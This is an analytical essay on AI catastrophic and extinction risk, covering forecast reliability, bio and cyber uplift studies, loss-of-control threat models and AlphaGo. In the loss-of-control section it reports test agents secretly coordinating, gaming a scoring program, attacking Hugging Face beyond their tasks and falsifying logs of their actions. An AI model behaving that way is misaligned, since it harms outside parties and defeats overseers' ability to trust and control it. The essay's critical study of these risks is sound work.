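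Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI existential risk are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a debate about legislation, but reasons for overestimation alone cannot show that the estimates are too high on balance.

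Speculative risk estimates also deserve suspicion because people tend to worry about the dangers with the highest estimates, and those estimates are likely to be too high. Suppose that 100 dangers each have a one in a million chance of ending humanity, and that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. By luck alone, the highest estimate will be roughly 10%. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. This is a good reason to discount the estimate for whichever speculative danger tops a list, although the right discount depends on the size of the errors, which nobody knows.

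The forecasters' assumptions about what people will do about the danger are also unclear. One commenter on the essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a useful product. If a forecaster says 0.4% because she expects governments and companies to work hard on safety, her estimate is a very poor reason to tell them to stop that work.

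### Public policy and private decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction from AI in public policy. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it has to justify this to the people who would have benefited, and it cannot do so by citing somebody's hunch.

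Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, support this with a different argument. They argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines such risk as the loss of very large amounts of future value. This definition depends on utilitarian ethics, hopes of transforming humanity through technology, and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They consider the approach undemocratic because most people do not share these values.

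The argument from legitimacy works best against bans and licences. It is much weaker against funding research, which takes little freedom from anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI risks. Even against restrictions the argument is incomplete, because people who are exposed to a danger can demand a justification too. If a government lets a company run a risky experiment next to a town, the residents will want to know why, and hearing that nobody could calculate the risk is unlikely to satisfy them.

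The argument does not apply to a student choosing a career or a donor choosing a cause, because their choices restrict nobody else. They can act on a hunch if they find it convincing.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Some people care about existential risk even when they think the probability is tiny. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies a loss by its probability, and the loss from extinction includes the lives of everyone who might have been born later. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could contain. With a number that large, almost any reduction in the risk seems to outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

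Thorstad argues that the people who do this calculation often do it wrongly. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies these errors:

- They treat a reduction in this century's risk as if it reduced the risk over the whole future.
- They ignore background risk, meaning that people who survive one danger may still die from another.
- They neglect population dynamics, which affect how many people will actually live.

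Background risk makes a large difference to the value of preventing extinction. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries, its chance of surviving them all is about 35%. Removing all of this century's risk raises that only to 39%. Thorstad thinks correcting the errors may reduce the value of preventing extinction enough to threaten the case for making it a priority.

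Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that believing in a high risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simple model where the risk in every century is *r*, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. Removing only this century's risk raises the figure to 1/*r*, a gain of one century whatever the value of *r*. At a risk of 20%, the expected future grows from four centuries to five, and at 1% it grows from 99 to 100. If each century is better than the last, the gain is larger when the risk is low, because humanity is more likely to reach the later, better centuries.

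Reducing extinction risk now is more valuable if the present is a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will soon fall to almost nothing. Uncertainty about later risks also strengthens the case for reducing risk now. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, compares a background risk of 0.1% a year with one of 0.01%. Those rates imply expected futures of 1,000 and 10,000 years. Someone who finds them equally credible should expect 5,500 years, whereas averaging the two rates would imply only about 1,800.

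These disputes are about the far future. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Thorstad's corrections weaken the claim that existential risk should come before everything else, but they are no reason to care less about a danger to people alive today.

### Aliens and an unfamiliar virus

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy accuse some sceptics of treating ignorance as a reason not to worry. These include Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who considers the future too uncertain for concerns about AI risk to be meaningful, and Littman, who compared work on AGI safety to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. The criticism doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that governments should do something about the risk.

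Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make it too easy to justify concern. They sort sceptical arguments by the type of mistake each supposedly contains, which leaves little room for a sceptic to be right. They also argue that people should prepare immediately because early superintelligence has a non-zero probability, but the same reasoning would justify preparing immediately for an alien landing.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by aliens, or by an unstudied virus that doctors have just found in twenty patients. Health officials would still be reckless to ignore the virus, even though most people would be right to ignore the aliens.

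The difference comes from what people do know. The virus exists, and other viruses have caused epidemics in ways that doctors understand. Laboratory tests are cheap and could settle a lot within days, while waiting might let the virus spread. Astronomers have watched the sky for a long time without finding any sign of aliens, and there is nothing to test. People who dismiss an alien landing are relying on this evidence, not on their ignorance of how aliens would behave.

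Another reader of the essay, who thought the idea came from Stuart Russell, varies the example by imagining that we receive very reliable but vague information that aliens will arrive in 20 years. Preparing would obviously be worth a lot of effort, even though we would know no more than before about what aliens want or can do and still could not calculate a probability of disaster.

Today, advanced AI is more like the virus than the aliens. AI systems exist and are improving, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. The comparison is imperfect because doctors have records of many epidemics, while no AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and nobody knows of a test that would settle within days whether one will. A danger can also deserve attention when it is probably minor, as a new virus does even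 though many new infections die out without causing an epidemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition of a speculative risk also gives a reason to study such risks further. *AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could resolve the uncertainty. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The astronomers kept measuring until they settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observations would be unlikely to settle whether it will happen. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm against the intentions of its developer or user, by far the most speculative danger they discuss.

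### Unreliable numbers and low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor show convincingly that speculative risk estimates are unreliable. The experts' 3% is not a measurement, and a forecaster's record in other fields does little to make it more reliable. This does not show that the risk is low, because an estimate with no good basis can be too low as well as too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to believe that the risk from advanced AI is low. In their 2024 essay, they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan answers a question about how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." A reader of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can forecast these risks, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make them worse.

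They have other reasons for confidence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that organisations will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that defenders can use AI too. These arguments could be right, but they depend on how companies behave and how well defences work, so a sceptic who relies on them needs evidence about AI. The lack of a reference class does not justify the same confidence.

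Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that when the probability is low and the stakes are high, the chance of error in an assessment often matters more than the assessment itself. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. These inputs are guesses too, but anyone defending a figure of one in a million has to be almost certain that the reasoning behind it is sound.

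Whether concern is warranted depends on what it leads people to do. The premise of the missing-path argument, that uninformed forecasts do not warrant concern, is true for decisions that depend on the size of the number. An official should not ban a product because of a 3% forecast, and a donor who ranks AI above pandemics because 3% is more than 1% is relying on an almost meaningless difference. But the health officials did not need a probability to start testing the virus, and people who want to find out how dangerous advanced AI is do not need one either.

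## Which capabilities serious harm requires

Health officials judge how dangerous a new virus is by testing how easily it spreads and how ill it makes people. People who worry about AI often ask instead how close a system is to AGI. In doing so, they assume the third premise of the missing-path argument, that serious harm from advanced AI requires AGI. Serious harm here means killing many people or shutting down services that a country depends on. Extinction is much more extreme and might require a much more capable system.

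When people picture AGI, they usually combine four properties:

- Breadth, which is competence at nearly all intellectual tasks.
- Human-like understanding, which is reaching results in the way people do.
- Autonomy, which is pursuing a goal through many steps without a person's direction.
- Superiority, which is doing a task better than people can.

A system can have any of these without the others. A Go-playing program can beat every human player and do nothing else. A ten-year-old has breadth, human-like understanding and some autonomy, but is better than adults at very little. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, acts autonomously once somebody releases it, but it understands nothing.

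Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* gives the example of WannaCry, a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of computers around the world in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry had autonomy but none of the other three properties. Someone defending the premise could reply that it was not AI, and that its power came from the skilled people who wrote its core. But then the question is only whether an AI system can supply that kind of skill, which requires much less than AGI.

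Whether an AI system counts as superior also depends on whom it is compared with. A system that helps a criminal only has to know more than the criminal does. One that breaks into a network has to beat the network's defenders. Only a system that tried to overpower humanity would have to be better than everyone working together.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could cause human extinction without ever being human-level or fully general. They think a system could be a threat without every skill in the definition of superintelligence, so they look for smaller sets of capabilities that would be enough instead of starting from superintelligence.

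Their main concept is prepotent AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would have two effects:

1. It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry.
2. No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they wanted to.

The definition covers only what the technology does to the world, so it applies however the technology works. It also allows for many systems acting at once, whose combined behaviour could cause a catastrophe even if none of them is general.

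Prepotent AI would not necessarily kill everyone, so Critch and Krueger add an argument about human fragility. People need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can work under the sea and on Mars. A huge and unstoppable change to the planet would probably remove at least one of these conditions unless somebody had taken great care to preserve them. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be uninhabitable. The comparison has the same weakness as the power-seeking theorems, since developers don't choose systems at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into safety, and they don't say how large it is.

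"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" suggests several capabilities that might make an AI system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals. This example does little to support the paper's argument that prepotence doesn't require AGI, because such a system would be autonomous, superior to human experts and very broad in its abilities. Most people would call it an AGI or something beyond one.

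Replication speed is a better example. A system might copy itself and use up physical resources faster than civilisation could respond. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself, because it only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. But a virus uses its host's cells to copy itself, whereas an AI system that multiplied in the physical world would need mines, chip factories and power stations. Running those without people might require most of the technological autonomy that the example was supposed to show is unnecessary. It would be much easier for a program to copy itself only between computers, but people would still be alive and could start switching computers off.

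The remaining capability is social acumen, meaning skill at manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources. This skill raises separate questions about how well a machine has to understand people.

Critch and Krueger show that extinction without AGI is conceivable, but they say they do not aim to argue that such a catastrophe is likely. They also say that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose an existential risk.

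### Why an "AGI moment" is the wrong thing to watch for

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, reached a similar view from the behaviour of current systems. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said there may never be an AGI moment if AI's capabilities stay jagged, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He expected systems that would be extremely stupid in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. He said AI might already have dangerous capabilities, so scientists needed to test for them carefully.

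If Bengio is right, it is a mistake to wait for AGI before worrying, because a model could become dangerously good at hacking while still failing at tasks a child finds easy. His remark that AI may already have dangerous capabilities is a reason to test for them, but not evidence that it has them.

Jagged capability can also protect people. A harmful plan usually needs several things to go right, and a system that is brilliant at four of them and hopeless at the fifth will fail unless someone else handles the fifth. How much protection this gives depends on the kind of harm:

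| Route to harm | Breadth needed | Autonomy needed | Superiority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in biology | Biology and laboratory practice | None, if a person does the work | Over what the user could find out alone |
| Cyberattack | Computing | Useful, but a person can direct the attack | Over the defenders of one target |
| Loss of control | Enough to keep running and avoid shutdown | Essential | Over everyone trying to stop the system |

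The table omits human-like understanding because none of these routes obviously needs it, except perhaps when a plan depends on persuading or deceiving people.

### Misuse in biology

Attacks with biological weapons are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim explains that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. The fear is that AI will supply the expertise. The attacker would have the motive, provide the money and do the physical work, so the AI system would not need autonomy or much ability outside biology.

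The physical work is the main obstacle to building a bioweapon. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that every step has to succeed, so seven steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of less than 1%. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with only one of the difficult steps. If AI raised the chance of success at that step to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.4%. But if AI raised four of the seven to 90%, the overall chance would be 8%, about ten times the original. The argument is therefore reassuring only if AI remains of little help with practical work.

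*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The participants worked alone and were trained only in safety and the use of language models. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

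Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

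Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect is unlikely, but that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

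An analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. The analysis is listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a roundup of articles. Better models won't quickly solve that lack of skill, but they may make fewer mistakes in their advice, and the trial's result could then go out of date.

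AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people, ten of them without a scientific background, attempted biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says novices with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on a virology problem-solving test, while leading experts averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% with no human involved.

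The novices therefore got about half as much out of the models as the models could achieve alone, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. With a more autonomous system, the user would not need to know these things, at least for planning. RAND tested whether AI agents can operate specialised biology software, which normally takes an expert (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). The agents were good at choosing suitable software but unreliable at using it. The companies' own models also refused many of the riskier requests.

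In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology made a stronger claim in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announcing that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. That claim is hard to reconcile with the trial's main result, although it is consistent with the gains on individual steps.

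On present evidence, AI gives a novice modest help with laboratory work. The trial provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, for whom good advice might matter more, and none about AI working without people. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. Today's models cannot yet supply the reliable advice and practical skill that serious harm in biology requires. Greater competence at law, history or running a business would not give them either.

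### Cyberattack

Attacking a computer network requires no physical work, so AI can do more of the attack itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Taking over one range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

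A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also solved a second range, which no model had solved before. But both ranges were weakly protected networks with no active defenders. The models started with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms.

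AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with much stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route, and published the results in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the systems, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

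This is a good example of jagged capability. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the models that did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but a model can fall short of that standard and still break into a network that professionals designed to be secure.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. A mistake in the range's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. Zero Energy was a small network with no users and nobody watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

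Current models may lack the ability to evade detection. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra had a 100% success rate at finding and exploiting weaknesses in individual challenges, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, and Sol scored 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see Astra succeed against fully hardened targets.

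However, many organisations are not fully hardened. Haigh also said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Attackers can also use AI that is not fully autonomous. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Anthropic thought the hackers very likely belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

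An AI system used for cyberattacks gains little from abilities outside computing, and a human attacker can make up for its lack of autonomy. An AI-assisted cyberattack could therefore do serious harm without anything close to AGI, though it would have to hit an important target, such as a hospital system with poor security, and get past its defenders.

### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system if it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. This route to harm requires more from the system than the others, because no human attacker supplies the abilities it lacks. The system has to be autonomous and better than the people trying to stop it at whichever skills decide the outcome.

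At the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI had seen early signs of the relevant abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models had spontaneously behaved harmfully. Seven months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI published its own findings in August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says that the agents escaped OpenAI's control and that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,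 2026).

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside the tasks OpenAI had given them.

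Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of getting in touch, the agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the program would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, it did not, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

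These agents were not AGI by any of the usual definitions. They had technical skill and several days of autonomy, but they misunderstood their situation. The misunderstanding made them more dangerous because it gave them a reason to attack a company unrelated to their tasks.

These systems did not show that they could survive attempts to stop them. They ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and their activity dropped sharply after many of the runs ended. A system that had truly escaped would have to keep itself running where its owners could not reach it, find computing power and hold out against people hunting for it. That takes a wider range of skills than hacking, because the system would have to handle money, hardware and setbacks it wasn't trained for.

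The investigators' account has limits too. They had so many long transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### How far the incidents generalise

Sceptics can fairly object that these events happened in tests. OpenAI had told its agents to find and exploit weaknesses, so their attack is less surprising than one by agents given an ordinary task, such as booking flights. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, but those tests were misconfigured. Veiga notes that people had disabled some guardrails in both companies' cases. The known damage was limited, and nobody has shown that agents capable of attacking one company could hold out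 for months against governments and security firms.

The case against generalising is strongest for extinction. The Live Science essay argues that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, so in most scenarios people could stop a hostile system by cutting off one of these. It adds that a cyberattack could cause extraordinary financial damage without threatening humanity's existence, because large parts of the world are only loosely connected to the internet or to advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report, published five months before the attack on Hugging Face, also judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control.

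The objections are weaker as reasons to doubt that AI could cause serious harm. The companies that the agents broke into were real, and ordinary businesses misconfigure software too. The disabled safeguards matter less if attackers can get models that have none. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are four to six months behind the best models. He expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027.

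One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot and possibly the last that people will get. Calling it a major warning shot is reasonable, since the attack showed that OpenAI's controls could fail in a way that hurt somebody else. But the suggestion that it may be the last is a forecast about much more capable systems, and the attack provides little evidence for it.

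The Live Science essay is sceptical about AGI and expects AI to end in disappointment. Yet it says the most worrying systems are incomplete ones with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure, because they may do harm without recognising it as harm. It therefore rejects the premise that serious harm requires AGI.

### Models that learn from human text

Some people think AI has become safer by becoming more human-like. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, explain that the classic arguments for existential risk relied on two ideas. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system might have almost any goal. The other, which also underlies the power-seeking theorems, is that gaining power, deceiving opponents and avoiding shutdown are useful for most goals. The standard illustration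 is an AI that turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips because some chance always remains that it has made the wrong number.

Language models don't look much like that. They learn by imitating human writing, and Salib and Goldstein think the models have picked up vaguely human goals along with human ways of reasoning. They also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found some truth in the idea that different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour, but thought people had vastly overstated the case that catastrophe is the default outcome.

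If this is right, it lowers the risk of losing control of AI, because a system with ordinary human aims has less reason to do something extremely harmful. The risk of misuse remains, because a criminal who gets past the safeguards of a helpful, human-like assistant can still use it.

Salib and Goldstein still worry about loss of control. Developers now train models to get correct answers to difficult questions by whatever reasoning works, which could pull the models away from human habits. AI systems that resembled people might still commit crimes and start wars, as rational people do when they compete for scarce resources.

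The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both worries. The agents were pursuing a harmless goal, a passing score, but they broke into a company and tried to hide evidence, much as the classic arguments would predict. They also behaved in human ways, forming teams, dividing up the work and writing excitedly about having found one another. But a system that writes like a person may not understand things as a person does, and in this case writing like people did not make the agents any safer.

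### Serious harm and extinction

Serious harm doesn't require AGI. WannaCry disrupted hospitals without using AI, hackers have already used AI against companies and governments, and models that nobody would trust to do an ordinary office job can now take over a hardened network in a test. People can reasonably disagree about how often AI will cause serious harm and how bad it will be. In biology, the best trial so far found that AI had little effect, and in cybersecurity nobody knows how the newest models would fare against alert defenders. Settling either question requires testing specific abilities, and the distance to AGI is a poor guide to the answer.

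Extinction is harder to judge. A hostile AI system would have to overcome organised resistance all over the world and, if it cared about its own survival, keep its power stations and factories running without human workers. That would take autonomy, superiority and great breadth in science and engineering. Such a system might not meet every definition of AGI. For example, it could be too expensive to meet Davidson's, or unable to write good novels. But it would have so much in common with AGI that someone who sees no path to AGI has some reason to doubt that such a system is near.

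A person with a biological weapon might not need such a broad system. An AI far better than any expert at designing diseases could be very narrow and have no autonomy. AI researchers have no special authority on whether any disease could kill everyone, including people on remote islands, because that is a question about epidemics. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall agrees with Marcus that most people in the AI industry who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to begin. Marcus considers the warnings plausible, though exaggerated about timing.

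The lack of a credible path to AGI is therefore some evidence against extinction in the near future, mainly extinction caused by people losing control of AI, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI will help someone shut down a hospital or a power grid.

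## What Go-playing systems show

People who doubt that AI will soon be dangerous often point out that machines don't understand things as people do. A common reply is that programs that play the board game Go beat the best human players without thinking like them. Sceptics also cite Go, because a Go program can only play Go, and few real problems are as tidy as a board game.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. With about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns in a game, there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, compared with 10¹²³ in chess. No computer can check more than a tiny fraction of them.

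### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, copes with this. It has three main parts:

- A policy network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it learned to predict the human expert's next move 57% of the time.
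- A value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo's developers had a policy network play against itself.
- A tree search looks ahead. The policy network tells it which moves are worth trying, and the value network saves it from having to follow every line of play to the end.

The search runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score:

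score = *Q* + *cP*√*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move, and *P* is the policy network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move, *T* is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

Suppose that only two moves are possible, *c* is 1, and *Q* is an estimated chance of winning. After 100 tries, the numbers might look like this:

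| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result (*Q*) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Policy network's probability (*P*) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tries so far (*N*) | 94 | 6 |
| Bonus | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Score | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The search tries B next, although B has done slightly worse so far and the policy network predicts that a human expert would probably choose A. If that try gives an estimated chance of winning of only 0.20, B's score drops to 0.57 and the search returns to A. But if 20 more tries raise B's average to 0.60, its score rises to 0.64 even though its bonus has shrunk to 0.04, and the search keeps exploring it. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried most often.

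AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, although Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo's developers then removed the human examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and learned only from games against itself. A single network both proposed moves and estimated who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the developers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better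 moves to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million practice games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later preferred new variations on them. But it was slow to learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

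### Intuition and move 37

Many strong players thought Go required intuition. David Levy, who has worked on game-playing programs for most of his life, thought the need for intuition would hold computers back. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he explains that experts often say one side's stones have "better shape" but cannot define or measure shape. He reasoned that programmers could hardly make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from experts.

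Levy's argument about Go relied on the lack of a credible path. He was right that nobody could write down what the experts knew, but AlphaGo's developers didn't have to. They trained a network on experts' moves, and it found patterns that predicted them. Their later system, AlphaGo Zero, used no expert moves.

The most famous example of AlphaGo departing from human habits is move 37 in its second game against Lee. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The selection rule allows such moves. A move that human players would rarely choose starts with a small bonus because the policy network gives it a low probability, but if the search tries it and the results are good, their average can make up for the small bonus.

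One move is weak evidence, because a move is easy to admire when AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis runs the company that built the program. After that game, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that a game against a superhuman player might look evenly matched to human experts right up until the machine wins. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added a note that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated his essay. AlphaGo Zero's 100 straight wins are much better evidence that a program can go beyond human examples.

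How much AlphaGo's method differs from a person's is also debatable. It examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov, and Silver and colleagues thought its approach was "perhaps closer to how humans play". A network that judges a position without searching ahead does roughly what players credit to intuition. AlphaGo's victories show that a machine can do this without anyone explaining how people do it, but not whether the machine does it the same way. The games that Go programs lose are the clearest evidence that they don't think like people.

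### What forecasters expected

In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the New York Times suggested that a computer might take a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, according to *Notch one more for computers*. By the 2010s most forecasts were much shorter, but many were still too long. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) quotes the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna as saying that many experts had not expected AI to master the game within a decade.

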